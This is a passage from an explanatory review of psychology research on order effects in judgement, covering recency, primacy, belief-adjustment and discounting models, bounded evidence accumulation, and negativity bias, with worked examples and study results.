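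Their remaining result does not fit the model. When each participant judged both orders, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how much the two items differed in value, whether or not they pointed the same way. The model predicts that in an evaluation task, two items that point the same way should produce no order effect, however much they differ. The result would be expected if participants had averaged the items, as in estimation, although the task called for evaluation. That explanation would reconcile the equations with the result but make the model less useful, because researchers could no longer tell from the task which version to apply.

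### Short and long series, simple and complex items

The equation describes a single adjustment. To predict judgements over a whole series of items, Hogarth and Einhorn added assumptions about when people adjust. People who must state a judgement after every item adjust each time. Those who give one judgement at the end may instead take the opening evidence as their starting opinion and make a single adjustment for all the later items together, which favours the early evidence.

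Complexity matters because nobody can hold several long, complicated items in mind and combine them at the end. People who read such items have to update as they go, even if no one asks them to. Length matters because people tire or become harder to move as a series goes on, which makes α and β shrink and pushes the result towards primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn counted up to about 12 items as a short series and 17 or more as a long one. For a mixture of favourable and unfavourable evidence, the predictions are:

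| Series | Judgement after every item | One judgement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long, simple or complex items | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

The top row matches the trait-list experiments well. The children Schlottmann tested fit only half of it, because they showed recency when they judged card by card but no primacy when they made a single judgement. Researchers have also tried the model on jurors and auditors, whose evidence is mostly complex.

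A single judgement at the end doesn't show whether the person has been updating all along, which makes the table harder to test. Schlottmann notes that Hogarth and Einhorn themselves thought continuous updating was the more common process, and that people often use it even when the experimenter wants only a final answer. A primacy effect then counts as a sign of one process and a recency effect as a sign of the other, so it is hard for any single result to contradict the model.

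### When good news counts as bad

People sometimes believe a claim less after hearing a weak argument for it. This cannot happen if the reference point is 0, because a favourable item then never lowers a belief. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) produced this effect with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. Participants acted as judges and had to say whether the sticks' average length was above five inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each could show the judge one. One contestant won if the judge decided the average was above five inches, and the other won if the judge decided it was below.

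A six-inch stick is weak evidence that the average stick is longer than five inches, but it is also the best that the contestant chose to show. About two thirds of the 723 participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When the opening stick was only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, these participants' judgements moved against the contestant, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the other participants' judgements averaged 50.1.

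The belief-adjustment model with a reference point of 0 fitted these judgements badly. It did much better with a movable reference point, which meant an argument had to reach some minimum strength before it counted as favourable. A model in which the judge reasons about why the contestant picked that stick did better still, although its lead over the movable reference point was small compared with the uncertainty in both scores. Barnett and colleagues focused on the judgement after the first stick, so these results do not test order effects. A preliminary analysis of judgements made after participants saw a second stick, from the other contestant, was consistent with order effects. The main results still suggest that order could matter even without fading or fatigue. If an earlier item sets the standard for later ones, a mediocre testimonial might help a product when it comes first and hurt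 it when it follows a glowing one.

### Tasks in which the strength of each item is known

Adjectives and arguments have no agreed strength, so a participant who seems to overreact to the last one may simply have found it stronger. Games with cards or coloured beads avoid this problem because the strength of each draw can be calculated. Daniel Benjamin reviewed this research in 2019 and found mixed results on order. Some experiments showed recency effects, while in others people read new evidence as support for what they already believed. People in these experiments usually change their beliefs too little, but they tend to overreact in some cases, including when the evidence is weak or contradicts an extreme starting belief.

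Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to the starting belief. In the standard example, one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test for it is right 99% of the time. A patient who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, but people who neglect the base rate put the chance closer to 99%.

Ashinoff and colleagues argue that recency comes from repeatedly underweighting the base rate. When evidence arrives in sequence, a person's previous belief serves as the base rate for the next judgement. If people give that belief too little weight at every step, the oldest evidence is discounted most often and counts least. For one simulation, the researchers set w₁, the weight on the old log-odds, to 0.88. After eight beads, the first has been discounted seven times and has 0.88⁷, or about 41%, of the influence of the last.

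Discounting the old belief also produces a contrast effect. It pulls the belief towards 50% at every step, which works against confirming evidence and adds to the effect of contradictory evidence. The simulation used a weight on the new item (w₂) of 0.51 for boxes with a 60:40 mixture of colours. With these values, someone who is 80% sure that the beads come from the blue box rises to only 80.6% after another blue bead but drops to 73.4% after a green one. Bayes' rule would give 85.7% and 72.7%.

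Such a person can therefore never become certain. As the belief grows, the discount removes more of it at each step, until the loss equals the gain from a new bead. With the simulation's values, the belief levels off at about 85%, however many blue beads appear in a row. A Bayesian would reach 85% after five blue beads and become more certain with each further one.

To test these predictions, Ashinoff and colleagues used boxes of beads mixed 51:49, 60:40 and 90:10. Participants gave an estimate before seeing any beads and after each of the eight, and they earned more for accuracy. On average, their final estimates were higher when the beads that favoured the correct box came mostly in the second half. The difference in final estimates between a sequence and its mirror image was larger when the evidence was more lopsided, and larger in people with a lower w₁. People also reacted more to beads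 that contradicted their current belief. A second group showed the same pattern.

Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people discount their earlier belief because they have only a rough sense of what it was. If you cannot tell whether you were 75% or 90% sure, it is reasonable to rely on that belief less. As this explanation predicts, people with a lower w₁ also tended to give more variable answers. This is a correlation between people, so it does not establish that an imprecise memory causes the discount.

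### A surprise after a run of agreement

People may instead overreact to one kind of new evidence, rather than discounting all old evidence. Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021), in *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?*, studied how people respond when a single contradictory signal interrupts a run of signals that agree. Participants watched the price of a share go up or down by 5 in each of six rounds. A good share had a 70% chance of rising each round, and a bad one had a 70% chance of falling. After every round, participants estimated the probability that the share was good. A chart showed all the earlier prices, so they didn't have to remember them.

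People changed their beliefs too little when the evidence was consistent and too much when it changed direction. A rise and a fall are equally strong evidence here, so a fall should return the belief to where it was before the previous rise. With a good share, however, the last rise of a run increased the average belief by 3.0 percentage points, and the fall that followed reduced it by 13.7. Under Bayes' rule, both changes would have been about 7.7 points. With a bad share, the corresponding changes were 6.0 and 14.3 points.

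In the next round, the price usually returned to its earlier direction, and participants reversed most of their overreaction. For a good share, they recovered 12.1 points after a drop of 15.6, by a slightly different calculation that also covered these rounds. If the experiment had always stopped at the surprise, it would have shown a large recency effect, but one more round would have removed most of it.

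Participants might have overreacted because they thought the price had started to turn. Kieren and colleagues checked this with a version in which people knew the future outcomes, and the pattern remained. The researchers favour an explanation based on attention. Participants answered faster and faster as a run continued, then slowed down when a signal broke it, especially after a longer run. People may stop thinking hard about evidence that only confirms a belief they consider good enough. Response times can't show that the extra thought caused the overreaction, though, since people may take longer because they have a bigger change to make.

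In the experiment, participants overreacted to a contradictory signal only after a run of at least two matching ones. Without such a run, those with a good share even underreacted. This counts against the discount rule, which for any w₁ below 1 predicts some overreaction as soon as a second signal contradicts the first. The belief-adjustment model makes the same prediction.

The latest evidence may weigh most even in a short series. In Sarnoff's card game, people who saw just two cards, a blue one and then an orange one, gave the blue deck a probability 8.2 points lower, on average, than people who saw the orange card first.

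Kieren and colleagues also looked for the effect in the stock market, using the earnings announcements of more than 1,400 American companies from 2009 to 2020. Share prices reacted more strongly to a surprise when it went in the opposite direction to the company's previous one. This finding is harder to interpret than the experiment because a company, unlike the share in the game, can really change from good to bad. The first disappointing result after several pleasing ones may therefore deserve a strong reaction.

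### A minority who overreact

People can differ widely around averages like these. In Sarnoff's game, most of the recency came from the minority mentioned earlier, who were 14 of the 47 participants in the version with weak cards (each card had a 60% chance of showing the deck's main colour). In a version with strong cards (80%), 11 of 48 participants were sensitive to order. The beliefs of these participants were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the contradictory card came last, depending on the version and on whether they had seen three cards or four.

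People who overreacted to the third card in one sequence usually overreacted to the fourth card in another (a correlation of 0.72), so occasional carelessness alone does not explain the overreaction. As with the share prices, the next card corrected the overreaction. Even the sensitive participants were within a few points of the Bayesian answer when the sequence did not end in a surprise.

These shares are probably underestimates. Sarnoff recruited 60 people for each version and dropped those who made certain mistakes in at least half of their answers. One of these mistakes was to answer with the strength of the latest card alone, which ignores the prior belief entirely and is an extreme form of recency. Some of the roughly dozen people missing from each version may therefore have been among the most sensitive to order. Kieren and colleagues likewise dropped 579 of their 2,061 recruits,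 mostly because their beliefs were far from correct.

Sarnoff's results count against the idea that recency comes from underusing prior belief. Sarnoff matched the single-card problems described earlier to the sequences. If someone was at 75% after three blue cards and then saw an orange one, the matching problem showed them 75% on a wheel and then an orange card. A person who habitually underuses prior belief should overreact to the orange card in both. But the order-sensitive participants ended 19 points higher in the matching problem than in the sequence, so they overreacted far less to the same card.

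An imprecise memory could explain part of this. The wheel displayed an exact probability, while the participants' own earlier answers were no longer on the screen, so they had reason to trust the wheel more. Imprecise memory explains the rebound less well. When a blue card followed the surprise, the same people ended about 13 points higher than in the matching problem. Someone working only from their current low belief would have had no reason to raise it so much. They seem instead to have reassessed the row of cards, which was still on display.

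The participants who were not sensitive to order also seem to have looked at the whole row. After equal numbers of blue and orange cards, nearly all of them answered 50%. But they were about 7 points more confident after three blue cards and one orange than after two blue cards, although the evidence for the blue deck is the same. They apparently noticed the number of cards as well as which colour was ahead. A rule that multiplies the old belief by a constant cannot produce this pattern. When Sarnoff fitted such a rule to all the participants, it underestimated the most common answer by at least 10 percentage points in 11 of 12 sequences, and adding a separate weight for contradictory cards improved it only slightly.

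The discount rule also implies that weights rise steadily from the oldest item to the newest, whereas a passing overreaction implies extra weight only for the last item. In Sarnoff's sequences of four, only the last place stood out, and it made almost no difference whether the orange card came second or third (about one point on average). Similarly, for the children in Schlottmann's experiment, the latest card had a strong temporary effect on top of a more stable belief that reflected all the cards.

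The two patterns may occur under different conditions. Ashinoff and colleagues used eight beads and Sarnoff only four cards, which are easier to take in at a glance. No one has yet tested both lengths on the same people with the same analysis. Until someone does, "people underuse their prior beliefs" fairly summarises the average bead experiment, but it is doubtful that it describes what most individuals do with a short sequence.

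How much evidence people receive at once also matters. In *Information Partitioning, Learning, and Beliefs*, Kieren, Mertes and Weber (2024) gave people the same information in either small, frequent pieces or larger, less frequent ones. The small pieces made beliefs too sensitive to recent signals and less accurate, and worsened recall. This agrees with Qiao and Lagnado's mock criminal case, which produced no reliable order effect when people read each side's evidence as a block.

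### Twenty-four events in minutes or in weeks

Nearly all of these experiments last a few minutes. To see whether order effects change over a more realistic period, Rottman and Zhang had 186 people learn about an imaginary medicine from 24 events. Each event showed whether they had taken the medicine that day and whether they had a certain symptom. The medicine strongly raised the chance of the symptom in one half of the series and had no influence in the other. Everyone did the task twice, with different medicines. The events came about 15 seconds apart in the short version and once a day, by phone, in the long version. In the long version, participants usually gave their judgements the day after the last event.

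Five measures covered how strong the effect was, whether to keep taking the medicine, what would happen the next day, the average effect over all 24 days, and how often each combination had occurred. None showed an order effect in the short version, but four showed recency in the long version, with the two orders differing by about a third to a half of a standard deviation.

Rottman and Zhang found at most suggestive evidence that spreading items over weeks creates recency. The long and short versions did not differ significantly on any of the five measures in the main analysis, but three of the five comparisons were significant in an analysis of only the first task each person did. Neither version showed any sign of primacy. This is a problem for the belief-adjustment model, under which 24 simple items count as a long series and should have pushed judgements towards the early events.

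Rottman and Zhang's results agree with Miller and Campbell's. In both studies, people showed no order effect when they saw the evidence back to back and judged it immediately, but they showed a recency effect when the evidence was spread over time and they judged it soon afterwards. Rottman and Zhang's memory tests don't support a simple explanation based on forgetting. After the long task, people recalled the last day no better than days in the middle.

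Participants were not deliberately answering about the present either, since the largest recency effect came from the question that explicitly asked for an average over all 24 days. When asked about the beginning and the end separately, they correctly reported that the medicine's effect had become stronger or weaker, although less clearly in the long version. Someone who kept only a running estimate, updated a little each day, could not have reported that change.

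## Why would early evidence get more weight?

Forgetting and discounting old beliefs both weaken early evidence, so neither can explain why the first adjectives in a list or the first clicks in a burst sometimes count most. A primacy effect needs a process that makes later evidence count less. People might stop paying attention, play down or reinterpret evidence that does not fit their first impression, adjust that impression too little, or make up their minds before the evidence ends. More than one of these processes may operate in the same task, and any of them can make position weights fall over the sequence. To tell them apart, researchers look for other effects that differ between them.

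### Fading attention

Anderson argued that the early words in a list of traits get more weight because listeners pay less attention as the list goes on. His evidence was that the effect disappeared when listeners had to recall the words or say them aloud.

Dennis and Ahn, in *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, tested a version of this explanation on people learning about causes. They showed 17 students the records of 40 patients, one at a time. Each record stated whether the patient had eaten a fictional plant and whether they had a certain reaction. In one half of the series, 90% of the patients had either eaten the plant and had the reaction or done neither, which suggests that the plant causes the reaction. In the other half, 90% had one without the other, which suggests that the plant prevents it. Over the whole series, the plant made no difference to how often the reaction occurred.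 On a scale from −100 (strongly prevents) to 100 (strongly causes), the average rating was 17 when the evidence that the plant causes the reaction came first and −3 when it came second.

A second experiment repeated the procedure with 62 students to test whether boredom was responsible. Some were offered $5 for answers within 7 points of zero, the correct rating. The average ratings for the two orders still differed by 19 points, and the reward had no detectable effect on this gap. Fewer than a third of those offered the money earned it. A third experiment used 80 patients, which should have widened the gap if tired participants were neglecting later evidence. The gap was 23 points, too close to the earlier 20 and 19 to count as an increase. When the two kinds of evidence were evenly mixed, the average rating was 2.6, close to zero, so people could learn from a series this long.

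Boredom is therefore an unlikely cause. But Dennis and Ahn acknowledge that offering a reward for the right answer does not prove that anyone looked harder at the records. People may also pay less attention because they formed a belief early and think they already know the answer, not because they are tired. If so, a clear break in the pattern should revive their attention. This seemed to happen in the share-price game described earlier, where participants slowed down and overreacted when a run of similar signals ended.

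This result is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner model, the dominant theory of how people and animals learn associations. In this model, each event changes a learned link in proportion to how surprising the event is. Evidence that the plant causes the reaction is more surprising after a run of contrary evidence, so it should have more influence when it comes second. Dennis and Ahn simulated the 40-patient series with 18 settings of the model, and 16 of them produced a recency effect. With 80 patients, every setting did.

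Causal learning doesn't always produce primacy, though. Rottman and Zhang found none with 24 events about a medicine, and López and colleagues found recency in 1998 when participants had to learn about several symptoms at once. Dennis and Ahn could not say why, but their third experiment makes it unlikely that the length of the series was the reason.

### Discounting items that do not fit

Someone who has heard that a man is intelligent and industrious may doubt that he is really envious, or treat his envy as a minor flaw. If this discounting causes primacy, later items should lose weight only when they clash with earlier ones. A few of Asch's listeners did play down "evasive" when it came at the end of an otherwise flattering list. But people who judged beads and share prices reacted more strongly to evidence that contradicted their current belief. This may be because a description of a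 stranger can be wrong, whereas nobody can doubt the colour of a bead.

It is tempting to assume that anyone who resists contrary opinions must show a primacy effect, because the first opinion they hear will set them against the second. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, showed mathematically that this does not follow. They modelled a person who hears an adviser's probabilities and revises their own. The person does not move at all if the adviser agrees with them exactly, or if the adviser considers possible only what the person has ruled out. In the version that gives both opinions equal weight, the rule for each outcome is

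new probability ∝ √(old probability × average of old probability and adviser's probability)

and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The old probability appears twice, which is what makes the person resist.

Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The first adviser is certain that it will stay dry, and the person's estimate falls to 36.6%. The second adviser is certain that it will rain, and the estimate rises to 52.7%. This is a slight recency effect, because the person ends closer to the second adviser. The second adviser's opinion was further from the person's own when they heard it, and this more than offset their resistance to it. Someone who simply averaged their own estimate with each adviser's in turn would have gone from 50% to 25% and then to 62.5%, so resistance to contrary opinions makes the recency effect smaller here but does not reverse it.

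In this model, primacy appears only when people move away from what an adviser tells them or give the first adviser more weight to begin with. The second possibility simply assumes that attention fades. Other kinds of stubbornness can produce primacy. In *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, Canic and Pachur (2014) simulated people choosing among several options by comparing each new one with their current favourite. The first option had an advantage only if people tended to keep their favourite regardless of its quality. Choosing among options differs from judging one target, but both models show that "confirmation bias" is too vague to predict the direction of an order effect.

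### Reinterpreting and distorting new information

Asch thought that early words change the meaning of later ones, as his listeners' readings of "stubborn" suggested. If he was right, people who heard different beginnings should interpret the same later item differently, rather than just give it less weight. Anderson's results are hard to reconcile with this account. If hearing "intelligent" changes what "stubborn" means, it should still do so when listeners say each word aloud, but saying the words aloud produced recency.

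A new item can also seem better or worse even though its meaning stays the same. In earlier experiments, people choosing between two options, such as two restaurants, interpreted new information as favouring whichever one they preferred so far. One explanation was that people want to see a clear difference between the options so that they can choose. In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) asked whether the same thing happens with only one option. They expected it would, because they thought people try to keep new information consistent with their first impression.

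In the first study, 118 students imagined that an aunt had given them $150 towards a personal digital assistant, a pocket computer. They read about six features of one device, each on its own page. Its functions were meant to be attractive and its price of about $199 unattractive. The other four descriptions were neutral on average in an earlier test. Half of the students read about the functions first and the price fifth, and for the other half those two pages were swapped. After each page, they rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that "This information makes the PDA appeal to me", and said whether they were leaning towards buying.

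| | Functions first, price fifth | Price first, functions fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards buying after the first page | 44% | 22% |
| Average rating of the four neutral features | 6.06 | 4.86 |
| Rating of the functions | 6.43 | 5.83 |
| Rating of the price | 5.02 | 4.06 |
| Would buy after all six pages | 48% | 22% |

Although everyone had read the same six pages by the end, the gap in willingness to buy was 26 percentage points, slightly wider than after the first page.

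Discounting cannot explain the ratings of the neutral features, because a neutral description contradicts nothing. Fading attention also cannot easily explain why one group rated the same descriptions more favourably than the other. However, the ratings may partly measure overall liking rather than a distorted view of each feature. Participants were supposed to consider only the current page, but someone who already liked the device might have agreed that it appealed to them whatever the page said.

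Bond and colleagues also overstate what happened to the price. They write that it came to look favourable to those who saw it late, but its average rating was 5.02, at the middle of the scale, so it had only stopped looking bad. For this one feature, complete discounting would produce much the same rating.

In another of their studies, they told 102 business students about a lottery with a $200 prize and a 2.5% chance of winning. Students who learned of the prize first rated its value to them at 5.14 out of 9, compared with 4.19 for those who learned of the chance first. They also rated the chance of winning higher (2.54 compared with 1.96). Asch's change of meaning does not explain this result, because "$200" doesn't have several senses as a word like "stubborn" does.

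Rating each item may have committed people to their first opinion. To check, Bond and colleagues reran the lottery study with 51 students and no ratings along the way. At the end, the students said how many columns of single-digit numbers they would add up in return for a ticket. They offered 45.5 columns on average when they read about the prize first and 26.2 when they read about the poor odds first. Primacy therefore doesn't depend on the interim ratings. But without those ratings, this version can't show that distortion was the cause.

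Their remaining study is weaker evidence. Fifty-four students each judged four applicants for a scholarship, and the researchers didn't try to influence their first impressions. Students who leaned towards an applicant after the first piece of information rated the later pieces more highly, by 1.3 points in one group and 1.8 in another. But some people are generous markers, and an applicant who is strong in one respect may be strong in others. Either would produce the same pattern without any distortion. The first study and the lottery avoid this problem because chance decided who saw what first.

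### Adjusting too little from a starting point

People may form an opinion from the first item and then adjust it too little as more arrives. This is usually called *anchoring and adjustment*, and the belief-adjustment model uses something like it to explain primacy when people give a single judgement at the end. In its plain form, anchoring affects the overall opinion but not how people value each later item. The ratings of the neutral features and the lottery prize don't fit this account.

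Participants might instead have anchored on their own previous answers, giving a 6 because they had just given a 7. If so, the effect should disappear when they give no previous answers, but it persisted in the second lottery study, where they gave none. Anchoring is much harder to rule out if the anchor is an unspoken first impression. Bond and colleagues accept this broader version and treat distortion as one reason why people adjust too little from the anchor. Dennis and Ahn leave open whether their students' first idea about the plant served as an anchor or led them to focus on patients who confirmed it.

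The pocket-computer result also conflicts with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency for a short series judged step by step. Bond and colleagues suggest that people may have given plenty of weight to the price, which came late, as the model predicts, but no longer saw it as bad by then. They contrast their result with a 1997 experiment by Highhouse and Gallo in which trained raters saw two samples of a job candidate's work. Each quality, such as tolerance for stress, looked good in one sample and bad in the other, and the raters gave more weight to the second sample. People may find it harder to distort new information when it directly contradicts earlier information about the same quality.

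This would reconcile the two experiments but not the research on trait lists. "Intelligent" and "envious" are different qualities too, yet people who rate the person after every adjective still show recency. The difference may depend on what people were asked, though this has not been tested. The device's buyers had to evaluate each feature before they said which way they were leaning, while people in the trait-list experiments gave only an overall rating.

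### Expecting the important thing to come first

Listeners might give the first word the most weight because they expect speakers to put important things first. If so, primacy would come from a sensible guess about the speaker, and it should disappear when listeners can't infer anyone's intentions from the order.

Sullivan tested this by telling some participants that a person had compiled the list of adjectives and others that a computer had put it in random order. Across the five experiments, Sullivan found no evidence that this information changed the primacy effect.

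A null result can mean that a study was too small, particularly when the effect is small, but that is less of a worry here. If the two groups were the same size and knowing about the computer removed the primacy effect completely, the difference between the groups would be twice as large as the average primacy effect across both groups. Its standard error would also be twice that of the average, so the difference would be as easy to detect as the average effect, which Sullivan did find.

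A partial role for speakers' intentions is harder to exclude. If the computer's shuffling only halved the effect, the difference between the groups would be a third as large, relative to its standard error, as the average effect. Listeners might also apply a habit from ordinary conversation without thinking about where the list came from. The null result suggests that people do not need to reason about a speaker to show primacy in a list of adjectives, although they can reason about why someone showed them a piece of evidence, as they did in the game with hidden sticks. Such reasoning also could not explain primacy in judgements of clicks or moving dots, where there is no speaker.

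### Deciding before the evidence ends

People may also give every item its full weight until they have enough evidence to decide, and then ignore the rest. Researchers who study perception call this *bounded accumulation*. The observer keeps a running total of the evidence and commits to an answer when the total reaches a limit, or bound.

Suppose that a favourable item adds 1, an unfavourable item subtracts 1, and a person decides as soon as the total reaches +2 or −2. If two favourable items come first, the person decides in favour, and two unfavourable items that follow do not count. The reverse order leads to the opposite verdict. In a series of four, the last two items matter only if the first two disagree, which happens in half of all sequences. Early items therefore have more weight on average across many sequences, even though the person weighted every item equally until deciding.

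Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested this in two monkeys. The monkeys watched a patch of moving dots, then looked towards one of two targets to show the dots' overall direction. The experimenters varied the share of dots that moved together and how long the display lasted, from 80 to 1,500 milliseconds. If an observer uses all the evidence, quadrupling the viewing time should halve the share of dots that must move together for a given accuracy. The monkeys improved at about this rate for the first 420 milliseconds or so, and more slowly after that.

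Researchers had often explained limited accuracy on long trials by a leak, meaning that old evidence drains away as new evidence comes in. A bound can also limit accuracy, but it should make the earliest motion matter most, whereas a leak should give the most weight to the latest. Kiani and colleagues looked at 1,811 trials of more than 700 milliseconds in which the dots had no overall direction. The motion still fluctuated by chance, and the early fluctuations predicted the monkeys' choices better than the late ones.

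They then tested this directly with one of the monkeys by very slightly strengthening or weakening the motion for 200 milliseconds in each of 18,017 trials. In trials of 700 milliseconds or more, early pulses shifted the monkey's choices, but pulses in the later half of the range of starting times had no detectable effect. This is good evidence against a leak, at least in this task, and is what we would expect if the monkey had already decided before the later pulses.

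*Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* (2026) reports similar results for two separated bursts of motion. Participants were more accurate when the stronger burst came first. A model with a single bounded total could account for this order effect, because someone who sometimes decides after the first burst will be right more often if that burst is the strong one. Accuracy did not generally fall as the gap between the bursts grew, so there was again no sign of a leak.

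However, falling position weights alone do not establish a bound. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, showed that when the experimenter fixes the viewing time, an observer who decides early can have the same falling weights as one who watches to the end but gives later evidence less weight. To help separate the two, researchers can vary the viewing time, or let people answer as soon as they are ready and fit an explicit model to their choices and response times.

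Early evidence could also get more weight without a bound. In *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques* (2018), both species changed how they weighted a stimulus over time, which suggests that giving early evidence more weight can be a flexible strategy. Early evidence may also change how later evidence looks, much as in the shopping experiment. *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* proposes such a process for vision. The strength of the effect would depend on whether the difficulty lies in making out each image or in working out what the image implies for the answer.

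Keung and colleagues explain uneven weights without either an early decision or a distorted view of the evidence. In their model, activity builds up as clicks arrive and also leaks away. The activity drives an inhibitory signal, which grows during the burst and reduces the effect of each new click. The weight of a click is proportional to

(share of its effect that has not leaked away by the end) ÷ (1 + inhibition when the click arrives)

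The top of the fraction gives more weight to late clicks, while the bottom gives more to early ones. Inhibition that builds up quickly, combined with a slow leak, produces primacy. When inhibition and leak are more evenly balanced, the weights have a hump in the middle, which was the most common pattern among participants. The model fitted participants' choices as well as the standard accumulation model did. The estimated balance between leak and inhibition differed as expected between people with primacy and people with a hump, but it didn't clearly distinguish people with flat weights or recency.

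Some patterns fit neither a simple bound nor a simple leak. *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* reports primacy for displays lasting one or two seconds, but extra weight on both the earliest and latest evidence for three-second displays. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (2021) points out that most of the conflicting results come from different people doing different tasks, which makes it risky to infer a different mechanism from each pattern.

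Bounded accumulation may apply to adjectives and reviews as well as to dots. This would help explain why primacy is more common when people give one judgement at the end, since someone who must answer after every item has less chance to stop early. It fits the pocket-computer study less well, because a shopper who had decided after the first page would have had no reason to see the later features differently, unless the ratings merely repeated the decision.

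## Does bad evidence outweigh equally strong good evidence?

Fading attention, distortion and early decisions would all favour early evidence, whether good or bad. A negativity effect occurs when bad evidence moves the verdict more than equally strong good evidence because of its tone rather than its position. This is different from noticing bad things sooner, remembering them longer or disliking them more. For example, a shopper may read a furious review twice and still give it no more weight than the delighted one next to it.

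Some of the research usually cited for the effect is about attention or memory. *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain* reports stronger brain responses to negative pictures than to positive ones that were equally probable, extreme and arousing, but the participants were sorting the pictures into good and bad, not combining them into a judgement. Memory often favours good items. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, argued for a general bias towards the negative but still concluded that people tend to remember good experiences better after a long interval. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, argues that bad impressions can also last without any extra weight, because people avoid those they dislike and so never see them at their best.

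### Four forms of negativity

Rozin and Royzman divided negativity bias into four forms. One of them, *negative potency*, means that a bad event has more psychological impact than a good event of the same objective size, as when losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. They also cite a study of American presidential elections in which the governing party lost votes because of economic downturns but gained almost none from upturns.

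*Steeper negative gradients* means that bad things get worse faster as they approach than good things get better. In a 1948 experiment, rats in an alley pulled away from the site of an electric shock and towards a site with food. Their pull increased more steeply with closeness to the shock than with closeness to the food. Rozin and Royzman found something similar when people rated a pair of events, one good and one bad, due on the same day. People rated the pair as worse if the day was tomorrow than if it was a month away.

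*Negativity dominance* means that a combination of good and bad things seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. Those values already include the greater potency of the loss, so losing $100 and winning $150 on the same day should feel neutral. If the combination feels bad, the person is showing negativity dominance. Contamination is a vivid example, since a cockroach can ruin a delicious meal by touching it, but no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetising.

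*Greater negative differentiation* means that people think about and respond to bad things in more varied ways than good things. For instance, they have a richer vocabulary for bad qualities than for good ones.

Potency and dominance matter most for judgements based on several items. Potency makes a bad item stronger on its own, while dominance gives it extra weight when people combine it with good items. Rozin and Royzman considered dominance more robust than potency. They cite a 2000 study in which Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis found no negativity bias when they compared impressions of people with only good attributes and people with only bad ones. If that result holds generally, people give bad traits extra weight only when there are good traits as well. The bias would still apply to most sets of reviews and most trials, because they contain both good and bad evidence.

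### A review without a systematic search

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research on daily events, close relationships, learning, health and first impressions. Bad events usually had larger or longer-lasting effects than good ones. In one study of everyday life, people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Baumeister and colleagues had hoped to find areas where good was consistently stronger, but they found none.

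The review shows that the pattern is widespread but does not estimate its average size. Baumeister and colleagues began with about 100 replies to an email they had sent to members of a psychological society, then looked for studies in each area, prioritising breadth over strength of methods. An unsystematic search like this can easily miss studies that found no difference.

Many of the comparisons also don't match good and bad events for strength. In a 1978 study, people who had been paralysed in an accident about a year earlier were less happy than a comparison group, while lottery winners were no happier than that group. But Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say whether winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad.

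They are less cautious about evidence against their claim. They suggest that people who remember good events better than bad ones are suppressing the bad memories, and they treat this suppression as a sign of how powerful bad experiences are. If better memory for either kind of event counts as support, it is hard to see what result would count against the claim.

### Matching by ratings

To compare the weights of good and bad items, researchers need items of equal strength. With trait words, they can find these by asking people to rate each word on its own. In 1965 Norman Anderson chose good and bad traits that were rated equally far from neutral in favourability, then asked people for their overall impression of someone with several of these traits. According to Baumeister and colleagues, descriptions with only bad traits produced impressions further from the midpoint than descriptions with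 only good traits did. Mixed descriptions produced worse impressions than a simple average of the traits would predict.

Anderson's first result conflicts with the finding by Lupfer and colleagues, but the result for mixed descriptions has more support. In 1974 Hodges had people rate pairs of traits and found that a simple average predicted the impression only when both traits were good. In every other pair, the more negative trait counted more.

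A study of behaviour found similar results. In *Attention and weight in person perception*, Fiske (1980) showed students slides of 16 people whose behaviour varied in how sociable or civic-minded it was. A preliminary study had measured how good or bad each behaviour seemed. Bad behaviour had more effect than good behaviour on how likeable the person seemed, especially when it was extreme.

Matching good and bad words by their ratings can hide part of the effect. If people rate "cruel" very low because cruelty already weighs heavily in their judgements, pairing it with an equally extreme good word removes that extra weight from the comparison. Any remaining difference therefore reflects dominance rather than potency.

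Ratings can also make equally weighted good and bad evidence seem unequal, because people may not start at the midpoint of the scale. Most people expect a stranger to be fairly decent. Suppose someone's starting impression is +1 on a scale from −4 to +4, and the final impression is a plain average of this starting point and two traits, so each trait has the same weight. Two good traits rated +3 give (1 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 2.3. Two bad traits rated −3 give (1 − 3 − 3) ÷ 3, or about −1.7. The good traits raised the impression by 1.3 points and the bad ones lowered it by 2.7, so the bad traits seem to count double. Measured from the midpoint, however, the good traits seem stronger (2.3 against 1.7).

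Anderson measured distance from the midpoint and still found a stronger effect for bad traits. A favourable starting point cannot explain that result, because it would have made the effect of bad traits look weaker.

Comparing an item's rating in a sequence with its rating on its own can also show where an order effect comes from. Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, point out that ratings might differ between two orders only because a bad item lowers the rating of a good one after it, while a good item does not affect a bad one after it. They therefore compared judgements made after a pair of items with judgements of the same items alone. In one dataset, 299 people read arguments for and against a change in behaviour and rated how likely an average American was to make it.

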